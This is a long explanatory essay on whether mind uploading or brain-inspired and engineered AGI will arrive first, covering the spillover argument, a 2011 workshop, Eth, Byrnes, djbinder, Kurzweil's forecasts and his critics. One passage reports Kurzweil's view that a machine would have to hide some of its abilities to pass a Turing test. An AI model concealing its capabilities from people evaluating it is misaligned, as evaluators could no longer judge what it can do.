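Uploading a person requires good working models of the brain's parts, and AI designers can use those models as soon as they exist. Copying a brain and designing a mind are therefore connected, though Hanson's argument treats them as separate projects. If designers need only some of what the copiers learn, research meant to produce an upload could produce brain-inspired AI first. This spillover argument is compatible with Hanson's premise that designing a mind from scratch is extremely hard, because designers wouldn't have to start from scratch.

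### From parts of a brain to an AI

An emulation needs models of how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, a map of the circuits those neurons form, and the rules by which connections change as the brain learns. Researchers won't obtain all of this at once. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, calls what they will have in the meantime "partial brain emulation", which might be as modest as an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron. The essay predicts that this stage will be long because some brain regions are much harder to reach with instruments than others, some cell types are rare, and some changes take milliseconds while others take days. Researchers could spend years able to simulate many of the brain's useful mechanisms but not a whole brain.

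AI engineers can use partial results because their systems don't have to reproduce a particular person. Suppose neuroscientists find the rule by which the cortex strengthens some connections and weakens others after a surprise. An uploading team would still have to learn how hormones and sleep alter the rule, whether it holds for every type of cell, and how to scan a person's brain. An AI company could put a simplified version of the rule into a neural network, replace whatever it doesn't understand with its own algorithm, and test whether the network learns better.

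Some engineers already plan to work this way, and Ray Kurzweil also expects AI designers to borrow from the brain. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation, has promoted the approach since 2015. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) describes how the initiative divides the work. People who know neuroscience draw a diagram of the brain's circuits, with a hypothesis about what each one computes. Programmers, who need little neuroscience, then build the components, often with machine learning. The smallest unit in the diagram is a population of similar neurons in one region. Yamakawa leaves out what happens inside a neuron, such as its metabolism, because it would complicate the design and take more computing power. Mandelbaum and Clow think an upload needs this sort of detail.

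In one of Yamakawa's examples, a loop through the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain) corresponds to actor-critic learning, a method in which one part of a program chooses actions and another predicts how well they will turn out. A dopamine signal corresponds to the prediction error. Yamakawa admits that neuroscientists have described the operating principles of only a few brain regions, so the initiative has to fill in the rest of its diagram with guesses that fit the anatomy. The project shows that engineers are willing to borrow selectively from the brain, but it hasn't shown that this leads to AGI.

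### The workshop of 2011

Many people who worried about AI safety took spillover seriously because they hoped for uploads. Anna Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority believed that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI.

After the 2011 summit, a smaller group met for two days and discussed whether anyone should try to speed up emulation. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The participants thought brain-inspired AI was likely to arrive before uploads.

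The group still wanted uploads, but worried that the neuroscience needed for a faithful copy would first let somebody build an AI that resembled a brain but had neither a human upbringing nor accurately copied human emotions. They also gave only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if engineered AI came first. The deciding consideration was that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, so the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate it. The same reasoning counts against speeding up engineered AI, which the Singularity Institute also opposed.

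The forecast that brain-inspired AI would come first reflects the judgement of a small group, and the report acknowledged that its method of collecting opinions had many shortcomings. The reasoning behind the forecast is more useful, but it has a gap, because a perfect model of a neuron might be no closer to a mind than a transistor is to a chess program. Defenders of the forecast reply that evolution shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain shows one working way to connect them, and that engineers could start by imitating its simpler subsystems. These are good replies, but they imply that knowledge of circuits and learning rules would be more valuable to an AI designer than knowledge of single cells.

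### What each route needs

Eth compares uploading with brain-inspired AGI and with AGI designed from scratch, which helps explain why partial success at uploading might be worse than none.

| Route | Main technologies | What its builders must understand | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI designed from scratch | AI research and computers | Algorithms that produce intelligence | Intermediate: fairly tidy, but without built-in human values |
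| Brain-inspired AGI | Neuroscience and computers | The brain's general principles | Lowest: untidy, and without built-in human values |
| Upload | Neuroscience, larger computers and nanoscale neural probes | How the brain's small parts work in detail | Highest: untidy, but with the values of the person copied |

Eth expects an AI's safety to follow a J-shaped curve as the AI becomes more similar to a human brain. Making an AI somewhat more brain-like would make it messier and harder to align with any chosen set of values, and it would inherit human values only if the likeness were very close. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that solving the whole problem of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad.

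Eth's proposed remedy is nanoscale neural probes, sensors small enough to record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. Nobody has built probes that can do this on the scale he envisions. He thinks uploading probably requires them, because he doubts that the combination Sandberg and Bostrom propose, scans of dead tissue and laboratory experiments on neurons, would capture enough detail. Cells can behave quite differently outside a living brain. Designers of brain-inspired AI have less need of the probes because they can tolerate gaps in their knowledge of the brain.

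The probes would also help brain-inspired AGI overtake AGI designed from scratch, but Eth thinks they could still make brain-inspired AGI less likely to come first. Suppose brain-inspired AGI were due in 2060, uploads in 2065 and AGI from scratch in 2090. If probes brought uploads forward by ten years and brain-inspired AGI by five, both would arrive in 2055. Brain-inspired AGI's lead over AGI from scratch would grow from 30 years to 35, but its five-year lead over uploads would disappear. The result depends on the dates, though. If AGI from scratch were due in 2058, the same probes would move brain-inspired AGI from second place into a tie with uploads for first.

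### How much must an uploader understand?

Spillover changes one side of the condition for uploads to come first. The designers no longer have to invent a mind. They have to learn the brain's useful principles and run them on what will probably be a smaller computer than an upload needs. Uploads therefore beat brain-inspired AI only if

T(principles) > max[T(scan), T(models), T(computer)],

where each T is again the year of first success. An uploading team would have to finish all its work before anyone extracted the principles.

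The science behind uploading might not yield AI first if, as Sandberg and Bostrom argue, models of the brain's parts are enough to emulate it. A team that followed their plan to the end might have a working emulation but be able to tell an AI company very little about how it works.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, used to stress this advantage. His foundation held a workshop on how emulation relates to AI safety (Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). In a later podcast interview, Koene called the idea that uploaders can simply scan the parts and put them together a bit naive. It assumes that they have collected the right data, converted it correctly into numbers for the model, and chosen the right kind of model, all of which needs testing. Before a team can ask whether its model matches one person's hippocampus, a region important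 for memory, it must check that the model works like a human hippocampus at all, which requires a fairly good idea of how human hippocampi work. Koene still thinks that uploaders needn't understand everything about the individual. They would build and test a general model of a human brain, then fit it to that person's data.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He doubts that anyone will upload a person without understanding how the brain's algorithms work, contrary to a view he associates with Hanson. He has argued elsewhere that people can run software they don't understand because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out instructions, and nobody knows neurons that well. Byrnes expects that some of what neurons do will be subtle enough for researchers to miss unless they have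 some idea of what the circuit is for, and so what to look for. He also thinks much of the brain's complexity would be unnecessary in an AI's code. So by the time researchers understood the brain well enough to make a good copy, somebody could already have written a brain-like AGI.

Koene's point about testing supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that uploaders need to recognise a properly working brain region, but checking a copy may take much less knowledge than building an AGI, just as a driving examiner can recognise good driving without being able to program a car to do it. Byrnes needs the stronger claim that what uploaders must learn about the brain's algorithms would be enough to write an AGI. That seems plausible for the brain's learning rules, which an engineer could try out directly, but less obvious for facts about how each region should behave.

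A team that copies a brain from component models alone can check the result without a theory of what the circuit does, using the roadmap's test on trained animals. But if the emulation doesn't give the trained response, the team learns only that something is wrong, which might be a chemical the scan didn't record, a wrong rule for changing connections, or a mistake in the wiring. Researchers could try the possibilities one by one, destroying a brain for each new scan, but a theory would shorten the search. So copying without understanding remains possible, but it may be slow, and any delay gives AI designers more time.

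A team could fill the gaps more quickly with machine learning, by leaving the unknown parts of its model adjustable and training them until the whole model behaved correctly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such a model might act like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly drift away from human behavior, because some of its learning rules would come from the training and not from the brain. This shortcut around understanding the brain would also be a spillover into AI, because the team would have found a way to turn an incomplete brain model into a capable program, which is what an AI company would most like to know.

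Another possibility is to do the research in a safer order. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes writes that people concerned with AI risk, himself included, have traditionally thought it desirable but unrealistic to get uploads before AGI. He considers how connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring, might change that. If a good human connectome already existed when somebody worked out the brain's learning rules, uploaders would have less left to do. In a reply to the LessWrong essay, Byrnes mostly agrees that research described only as "whole brain emulation" is likely to do harm, but he makes an exception for mapping whole brains. The exception is reasonable if wiring maps are of little use to AI designers. But if the brain is useful to engineers partly because of how its neurons are connected, as was assumed in the reply about transistors, a map would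 help AI designers too.

One organisation could also keep everything secret until it had a complete upload. The LessWrong essay's author thinks it somewhat implausible that such a project could avoid leaks, because it would need to be large and well funded and would take many years of difficult work.

### Should anyone try to get uploads first?

Suppose a determined effort could still bring uploads forward enough to arrive before AI. The usual case for trying is that an upload would have human motives, and that people know roughly what a human mind can and can't do. Eth adds that the first upload would be unlikely to lead to an immediate takeover of the world, since billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has managed it. He also expects people to choose candidates more ethical than themselves, at least while uploading is new and the public is arguing over who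 should go first. Because uploads could think quickly, they could give an AI far more feedback about human values than biological people could in the same time.

Some people find this case more urgent now that forecasts put AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) invited researchers to consider whether emulation and brain-computer interfaces could be sped up enough to change the order in which technologies arrive. The hope was that software minds with human values would make unaligned AGI less dangerous.

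Few supporters think uploads would be the final stage. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as "not a stable resting point" but says it may help people build safe AI. Eth accepts Bostrom's point that a second transition would follow, and expects it to be the more dangerous one. His case depends on uploads handling it better than we would. He argues that if a team of fast, carefully chosen uploads couldn't design a safe AGI, biological people would be even less likely to succeed.

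But uploading would speed up careless researchers too. A safety team that gained a thousand years of thinking time would face rivals who had gained just as much, unless it controlled most of the uploads. Who owned the first uploads might therefore matter more for safety than how human they were. Eth acknowledges that fierce competition in Hanson's imagined economy of uploads might lead firms to treat safeguards as a luxury. But Hanson expects uploads to be more rational, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, which would help.

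The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects the idea of making a superintelligence by emulating brains. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, by the LessWrong user djbinder, gives a more detailed criticism. It calls the safety case for uploads weak, partly because small chemical changes can alter how a person thinks and feels. Antidepressants change emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might therefore be "effectively drunk or insane".

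Eth, by contrast, counts the brain's resilience to small disturbances as a reason to trust uploads. The two views conflict less than they seem to. djbinder notes that people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This suggests that moment-to-moment processing tolerates errors, though learning and mood appear more delicate. A psychiatrist could probably spot an upload who was incoherent on the first day, but would have much more trouble predicting that an apparently healthy one would become paranoid after a year. If the upload is supposed to spend that year designing an AGI, gradual drift matters more than first-day incoherence.

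djbinder thinks even a perfect copy might not deserve much trust. People aren't reliably trustworthy in ordinary life, and an upload's circumstances would be extremely unusual. Researchers can also see much more of what goes on inside a language model than inside an upload, and will have put far more effort into aligning and testing it. The point about visibility is only partly convincing, because an upload's owners could read the state of every simulated synapse, though they would lack practice in interpreting it. Making an upload far more intelligent, as some supporters hope to do, would be a bigger change than any drug makes, and djbinder expects its effects to be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose structure people designed.

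A more modest proposal is to study an upload as a working example of human values. djbinder replies that language models already contain a rich model of those values, learned from human writing, and that researchers can interview people without killing them. Unlike interviews, though, an upload would let researchers run the same mind through the same decision many times while changing one detail. That leaves open whether such experiments would be worth the cost and delay, and whether they would be fair to the upload.

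### Would paying for emulation speed up AI?

The participants in the 2011 workshop opposed pushing emulation partly because they thought it would bring AI sooner. djbinder estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation, made before AGI, would bring AI about a day sooner.

The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, so a year of the relevant neuroscience would bring AGI forward by 3% of a year, or eleven days. That research costs between $1 billion and $2 billion a year, so $100 million pays for roughly 7% of a year's work and would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days. Less and more generous assumptions give estimates from 0.2 to 4 days.

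The figure of 3% comes mainly from history. djbinder reviews the major innovations in deep learning and finds that few owe much to neuroscience and that its contribution over the past five years looks negligible. Even the resemblance between dopamine and the prediction errors in actor-critic learning, which Yamakawa uses, is a doubtful example of borrowing. Richard Sutton developed the underlying algorithm from behavioural psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before neuroscientists reported the matching dopamine signal in 1997. To allow for a surprise, djbinder also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience will supply a missing insight worth five years of AI progress. That would raise neuroscience's contribution to 10%, the figure behind the four-day estimate.

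If this is right, spillover is a poor reason to refuse a modest grant for brain emulation. It also becomes a weaker explanation of why AI would arrive before uploads, since engineers would be building AI mostly without neuroscientists' help. But the estimate assumes that money for emulation is no more useful to AI than other spending on the relevant neuroscience. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that ordinary neuroscience will produce few dangerous partial emulations any time soon, because it isn't aimed at running the brain's algorithms on a computer. Emulation research does have that aim, but even if each dollar of it did ten times as much for AI as a typical dollar of neuroscience, $100 million would speed up AGI by only about eight days. A project to complete a human upload, however, would cost billions and would have to discover the brain's learning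 rules along the way, so scaling up the $100 million estimate isn't enough to predict its effect on AI.

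## How does Kurzweil expect intelligence to be built, and where does uploading fit?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil welcomes the spillover that worried participants in the 2011 workshop. He expects neuroscientists to find out how the brain thinks, engineers to build its methods into machines, and those machines to reach human level by 2029. He expects uploads about ten years later. His fullest account of this sequence is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He uses "the Singularity" to mean a period of extremely rapid technological change, starting around 2045, in which human and machine intelligence merge.

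### Two estimates of the brain's computing power

Kurzweil estimates that re-creating human abilities takes about 10^16 calculations a second, and that re-creating a particular person takes about 10^19. He gets the larger figure by counting connections. He assumes 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. A connection can pass on a signal about every five milliseconds, so a brain has roughly 10^16 synaptic events a second. Each event sets off complicated interactions inside the receiving neuron, and models of single neurons suggest that a computer needs about 1,000 calculations to reproduce them:

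10^16 events per second × 10^3 calculations per event = 10^19 calculations per second.

Kurzweil gets the smaller figure by estimating how much computing a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scaling up to the whole brain. One example is Moravec's retina comparison in *Power and Presence* (1998), which gives about 10^14 calculations a second. Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist who builds software models of hearing, estimated that a program needs 10^11 calculations a second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14 for the whole brain. Simulating 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum, a region involved in learning skills, took 10^8, which scales up to 10^15. Kurzweil adopts 10^16 to be cautious.

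This equals the number of synaptic events in a brain only by coincidence, because it allows for the calculations in a program that may contain nothing like a synapse. Kurzweil's earlier figure did not separate calculations from synaptic events so clearly. In a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he credits the brain with 20 million billion calculations a second, which is what one calculation per synaptic event would give.

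The functional estimate is lower because a program can often reach the same result in fewer steps. Kurzweil compares this to implants that replace the function of a pancreas by measuring glucose and releasing insulin, without simulating its cells. These implants, like artificial hearts, work because engineers know what the organ does, and they know much of what the retina does too. But nobody can specify as exactly what the brain does when a person follows an argument or plans a career, and none of Kurzweil's three examples comes from the regions that do this. Their rough agreement is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

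On Kurzweil's trend, though, underestimating the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. His estimate for uploading may well be too low by that much. He calls 10^19 an upper bound, but Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a model at the level of electrophysiology is 1,000 times higher.

By Kurzweil's estimates, copying a person takes 1,000 times as much processing as re-creating human abilities, and 100,000 times as much memory. He reckons that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as the board positions a chess master recognises. If these are 1% of everything the expert knows, and each chunk takes a million bits, human abilities need 10^13 bits of memory. For an upload, he allows 10^4 bits for each of the brain's 10^14 connections, or 10^18 bits.

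### Learning the brain's methods

Kurzweil thinks fast hardware is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. He proposes to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers would scan a brain region, model its neurons and connections, and compare the model's behaviour with experiments on real brains. They would then look for a simpler description of what the region does, improve on it, and run it on electronics about a million times faster than neurons.

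Kurzweil's best example is Watts's work on hearing. Watts used studies of particular types of neuron and their connections to write software that locates and identifies sounds in real time, using five parallel pathways. People locate a sound partly by the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. An engineer who knows this can write a routine that compares the signals from two microphones, without simulating neurons.

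In 2005 Kurzweil expected researchers to understand all of the brain's several hundred regions within two decades. He was optimistic partly because the brain's initial design must be short. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he thinks would compress to between 30 and 100 million, and only a little over half of that concerns the brain. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring pattern of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. When Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later objected that the brain gets harder to understand as research advances, Kurzweil replied with this argument. But a short design isn't necessarily easy to discover.

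By the time he published *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil thought the job was smaller. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he argued that the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up about 80% of the human brain, runs the same algorithm everywhere, using a module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times. If he is right, engineers need to understand one module very well and can skip much of the region-by-region work. He acknowledged that this goes against the spirit of a lot of neuroscience. He also points to evidence that the fibres connecting the neocortex form a regular grid. That fits his theory but doesn't prove it, because circuits with similar layouts could follow different rules.

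### How a hierarchy of recognisers reads a word

In Kurzweil's theory, each module is a pattern recogniser. It becomes active when it receives signals for enough parts of its pattern, and its own signal then counts as a part of larger patterns. Wadhawan (2014) goes through Kurzweil's example of the word "apple" in *Kurzweil's Pattern Recognition*, a series of blog posts about the book.

Suppose a woman is reading I ATE AN APPLE with the last letter smudged. The lowest-level recognisers respond to single strokes. Two slanting lines and a crossbar activate the recogniser for A, which signals every word recogniser whose pattern includes an A. APPLE and APRIL are now both possible. The second P rules out APRIL, and by the time she reaches the L, only a few words are left, including APPLE and APPLY.

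Higher recognisers also send predictions down the hierarchy, which the review site Fourmilab illustrates with a smudged letter like this one. The APPLE recogniser has nearly all its parts, so it signals the recogniser for E, which then needs less evidence than usual to activate. The APPLY recogniser does the same for Y. But the words I ATE AN have already activated recognisers for larger patterns, and these strengthen APPLE because a food is much more likely than a verb to come next. One horizontal stroke showing through the smudge may now be enough for her to read an E.

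Other hierarchies respond to the sight of an apple and to the sound of the word "apple". According to passages that Wadhawan quotes, the recognisers get their connections from experience, so these hierarchies are not in place at birth. When a child meets a pattern that no recogniser matches, the neocortex stores the pattern and links it to the simpler patterns it contains.

A machine built on this plan would also need an education. In *How to Make a Mind*, an extract from the book, Kurzweil (2013) proposes starting with networks that engineers have already trained to recognise speech, printed characters and the structure of language. The machine would then read the web's billions of pages repeatedly, learning roughly one level of ideas each time. He would add one module to check the machine's knowledge for contradictions and another to search unrelated fields for solutions to open questions.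 Once one machine had learned something, others could copy that knowledge in minutes or seconds.

Kurzweil's theory explains recognition better than motivation. He traces people's goals to brain centres for pleasure and fear that are older than the neocortex. His machine would have no such centres, so its designers would have to choose its goals. He suggests the goal of making the world better, but asks for whom it should be better.

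### Copying principles and copying a person

In an imaginary conversation in the 2005 book, Sigmund Freud asks Kurzweil whether he intends to reverse-engineer the brain of a man, a woman, a child, a genius or a murderer. Kurzweil answers that he means all of them, because he is looking for the principles they share. He therefore expects people to design AI only partly from scratch. Engineers would write new programs containing nobody's memories, but many of the methods would come from brains. In Eth's classification, this is brain-inspired AI.

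Copying a person is very different from this, as Kurzweil's own numbers show. The genome's compressed instructions come to less than 10^9 bits, and a finished brain contains about 10^18, so growth and experience have made the brain's contents roughly a billion times larger than the design. His theory of the neocortex suggests that this is because people have much the same recognisers but differ in the patterns that theirs have learned. An AI designer needs to know how a recogniser works and forms connections, and can then teach the machine from books, whereas somebody who wants to upload Jane Smith needs the connections that her life has produced.

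| | Copying the brain's principles | Copying a person |
|---|---|---|
| Whose brain to study | Many people's | The person's own, in full detail |
| Calculations per second | 10^16 | 10^19 |
| Memory (bits) | 10^13 | 10^18 |
| When $1,000 buys the hardware (2005 forecast) | About 2020 | Early 2030s |
| Test of success | A judge can't tell the machine from a human being | A judge can't tell the upload from that person |
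| Forecast date of success | 2029 | End of the 2030s |

### Why uploads come after AI

Kurzweil accepts that people could, in theory, upload a brain without understanding its overall plan, but he doubts that it would work in practice. Researchers would have to know which molecules in a synapse matter, and whether to record their quantity, position or shape. He thinks they can settle this only by confirming their theory of how the brain works with a simulation of human intelligence that passes the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

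Kurzweil treats human-level AI as a step toward uploading, so on his view uploading can't be a prerequisite for AGI. His reasoning resembles Byrnes's and is open to a similar reply. Researchers might learn which details matter from Sandberg and Bostrom's test on trained animals, without building a human-level AI.

Kurzweil has long kept to 2029. In an earlier Scientific American essay, *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he forecasts that people will have largely mastered the software of intelligence by then. *The Power of Ideas*, an extract from the 2005 book, gives the intermediate steps. Supercomputers would have enough power by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, and researchers would have good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Uploading would also need nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, to scan the brain from inside its capillaries, and he expected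 the technology for these by the late 2020s.

Kurzweil's date for uploading hardware is optimistic even compared with other figures in his book. He writes that $1,000 will buy 10^19 calculations a second in the early 2030s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs his argument for 2045, cites another page of the book that puts the figure for the same period at only about 10^17. The higher figure probably assumes specialised chips and the use of other people's idle computers, which he also relies on when he moves the date for functional hardware from 2025 to 2020. The 2045 date doesn't depend on uploading anyone. AI Impacts finds that it comes largely from extrapolating hardware, together with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

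Kurzweil considers a gradual kind of uploading more important than scanning and copying a brain. He expects people to add artificial parts to their brains, first for routine work such as processing what they see and later for reasoning. He expects the artificial part to do most of the thinking by the 2030s and to be billions of times more capable than the biological part by the 2040s. He says people would then have effectively uploaded themselves without noticing the transfer. But adding to a brain doesn't copy what is already there. A woman whose artificial part did nearly all her thinking might still keep her childhood memories in biological neurons, and lose them when those neurons died. She would count as an upload, in the sense used here, only if those memories had also been copied.

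In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045. He now expects people to connect their neocortex to cloud computers during the 2030s, whereas in 2005 he expected nanobots to begin extending people's intelligence in the 2020s. He also expects superhuman AI to help engineers design the connection, so on this newer account AI comes before gradual uploading too.

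### What has held up

Of Kurzweil's forecasts, the one for human-level AI by 2029 has held up best. He recalls that a 2018 survey of AI experts gave an aggregate date of around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date, and it later moved as early as 2026. Given what AI can do now, 2029 looks realistic and may prove late. He judges the forecast by the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which are stricter than most versions of the Turing test. He thinks a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because answering every mathematical question instantly would give it away.

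Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have a mixed record. Supercomputers reached 10^16 calculations a second in 2011, about when he expected, but cheap computers have improved more slowly than he forecast. In 2005 he wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, which would multiply it by about 260,000 over eighteen years. In his 2024 book he puts the actual improvement at about 11,200 times, a doubling every sixteen months. His 2005 estimate for personal computers was more than 10^9 calculations a second. Even starting from 10^10, that improvement gives only about 10^14 for $1,000, a hundredth of the 10^16 he had forecast for 2020.

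AI companies got around this by spending far more than $1,000. Kurzweil reports that a Google cloud machine could do about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a second in 2023, more than he estimates an upload would need. Nobody could use it to run an upload, because nobody had a suitable scan or model of a human brain.

His forecasts about the brain have been his least accurate. Two decades after the 2005 book, neuroscientists still don't understand every brain region in detail, and nobody has scanned a human brain with nanobots. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he chooses technologies that fit his exponential trends and tells overly detailed stories about the future. The nanobots are a good example of excessive detail, because he could have forecast AI by 2029 without them.

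AI has therefore come close to his schedule, even though the brain science he expected to produce it has not. In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil was unenthusiastic about neural networks and preferred hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence from observable data, such as a speaker's words from the sound. He planned to tune these models with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a design and keep the best versions. In the 2024 book, he credits the recent advances to neural networks with many layers, which became practical with cheap computing power and plentiful training examples. Engineers typically start such a network with random connection strengths, then adjust them after each answer until the answers stop improving.

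Kurzweil describes neural networks as roughly modelled on brains, but he says people devised the method before they knew in detail how biological networks are organised. He sees it as an advantage that people can use the method to solve problems they don't understand, which is nearly the opposite of reverse engineering. People took a general idea from the brain, a network of simple units that learns by changing its connections. This is much less than Kurzweil had planned to borrow, and it fits djbinder's history of deep learning.

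Kurzweil's plan for educating a machine looks better. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, though their designers train all the layers together instead of waiting for the machine to master one level of ideas before starting the next. He was also right that the design could be short and that learning could supply most of the content, although the design didn't come from the genome or from brain scans.

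This weakens his argument that AI will come before uploading, even if that order turns out to be right. He expected human-level AI to confirm a theory of the brain, which uploaders could then use to decide what to scan. A language model that passed the Turing test would not confirm such a theory, because nobody built it from one. Uploaders would still have to find out which molecules in a synapse matter. AI might speed up that research, as Kurzweil now expects it will for brain-computer interfaces, but someone would have to collect the data from real brains.

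## Do the critics of the singularity leave uploading standing?

Several of the arguments made by Kurzweil's critics apply to copying a brain as well as to designing a general intelligence, and one applies only to copying. That makes it harder to argue from them that uploading must come first, even though copying could be the only way left to get a general intelligence if the critics are right that engineers won't design one.

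An argument supports the claim that uploading must come first only if it rules out engineered AI and leaves uploading possible. If it rules out only uploading, it counts against the claim. If it rules out both, nobody gets AGI, and the claim is only trivially true. An argument that rules out neither has no bearing on which comes first. Some critics discuss only this century, so "ruling out" a technology may just mean showing that nobody will have it by the end of the century.

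### Doubts about runaway growth

Much of the writing against the singularity is about what happens after the first human-level machine. Kurzweil expects such machines to design better ones at increasing speed. Suppose instead that a mind twice as intelligent is ten times as hard to design. The first human-level machine might then work for decades on a slightly better successor, and there would be no intelligence explosion. But that first machine would still exist, and nothing in this argument shows whether somebody designed it or copied it from a brain.

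Some critics mix arguments about how fast AI would take off with arguments about whether uploading or general AI will come first. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, says that a rapid takeoff is unlikely even if somebody builds a human-like AI. That doesn't affect which comes first. He also says that very little work is being done on such AI because people have little incentive to do it. That would affect the order, but it is out of date, since several of the world's richest companies now compete to build general AI.

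### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011 in response to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think all three are unlikely by 2045, and they expect people will still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity is near.

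Their main reason is what they call the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories become more complicated. In passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, Allen and Greaves add that discoveries in such fields come irregularly, with insights that nobody can schedule. So they see no reason for brain science to speed up the way computer chips have, though they suppose that a singularity might happen one day.

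They also argue that copying a brain would not avoid the brake. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, they say, isn't enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer also needs to know how the parts work together. They report that researchers have tried hundreds of times to link simulated neurons, and that a good simulation always required a lot of knowledge about what the neurons do and how their connections change. If they are right, the brake delays both uploads and engineered AI.

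Hanson replied in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would certainly fly. He says people need to understand a system to know which details they can safely leave out, but not if they can keep them all. He expects computers to become fast enough for this within a century. He adds that a brain's function is to process signals, so those signals must be fairly well insulated from everything else going on in the tissue. A biologist commenting on the post doubted that this holds for long-term memory, given what alcohol and concussion do to it.

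If Hanson is right about copying, and Allen and Greaves are right about designing, uploads probably come first. This is the best use a believer in the timing reading could make of the complexity brake. But in his reply, Hanson addresses the cost of computing and says little about measurement. A programmer can't keep a detail that no scan recorded, and someone has to know which details to record.

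In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complains that Allen cites only an essay Kurzweil wrote in 2001 and ignores the arguments in his 2005 book. His main answer to the brake is that the genome holds only a short design for the brain. If so, scientists will eventually run out of new layers of design to find, and the brake should ease. But this helps people who want the brain's general principles much more than people who want to copy a particular brain, because most of that brain's contents aren't in the genome.

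AI Impacts finds it hard to judge the argument in either direction. Slow progress and a long way to go don't imply that scientists will miss a given date, unless somebody measures both. Developments since 2011 are more informative. Allen and Greaves wrote that nobody could create the necessary software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. Engineers have now trained AI systems that do research-level mathematics and long programming jobs, even though cognition is still poorly understood. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but AI engineers didn't have to wait for the neuroscientists, so the argument now counts mainly against uploading rather than against both technologies.

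### Machines that nobody would want

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross published *Three arguments against the singularity* in 2011, partly because readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept assuming he believed in the singularity. The essay covers superintelligent AI, mind uploading and the idea that we live in a simulation. Stross says he can't prove any of them impossible, but he guesses that all three are unlikely.

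Stross argues against superintelligent AI because engineers would first have to build human-equivalent AI, and he thinks they won't want to. Human intelligence evolved to help human bodies survive, but people who spend a lot of money on a machine want work from it. They don't want it to sleep for 30% of the time, suffer from moods or have plans of its own, and Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue about where to go. He also thinks ethical objections might stop the research. If switching off a conscious program could be murder, governments might restrict such experiments as they restrict those on human embryos.

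Stross is more lenient about uploading. He calls it "not obviously impossible" to anyone who doesn't believe the mind is separate from the body, and says we may eventually see it. (In response, the blog Astrogator's Logs reprinted *Ghost in the Shell* (2009), which argues that human brains will never live in a computer.) His objections are mostly about what would follow. He expects a religious war over uploading, because a working upload would seem to refute the idea of an immortal soul. He also doubts that uploads would thrive, since human minds evolved to live in bodies among other living things, and he suspects that simulating the body and its surroundings would be harder than simulating the mind.

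In the comments below the essay, he is more sceptical about the technology. He points out that chip makers are already working at 20 nanometres and are close to the limits of miniaturisation. He also suspects that the physical layout of a brain matters in ways that a list of connections would miss. He notes that the way a genome is folded inside the cell affects which parts of it are active.

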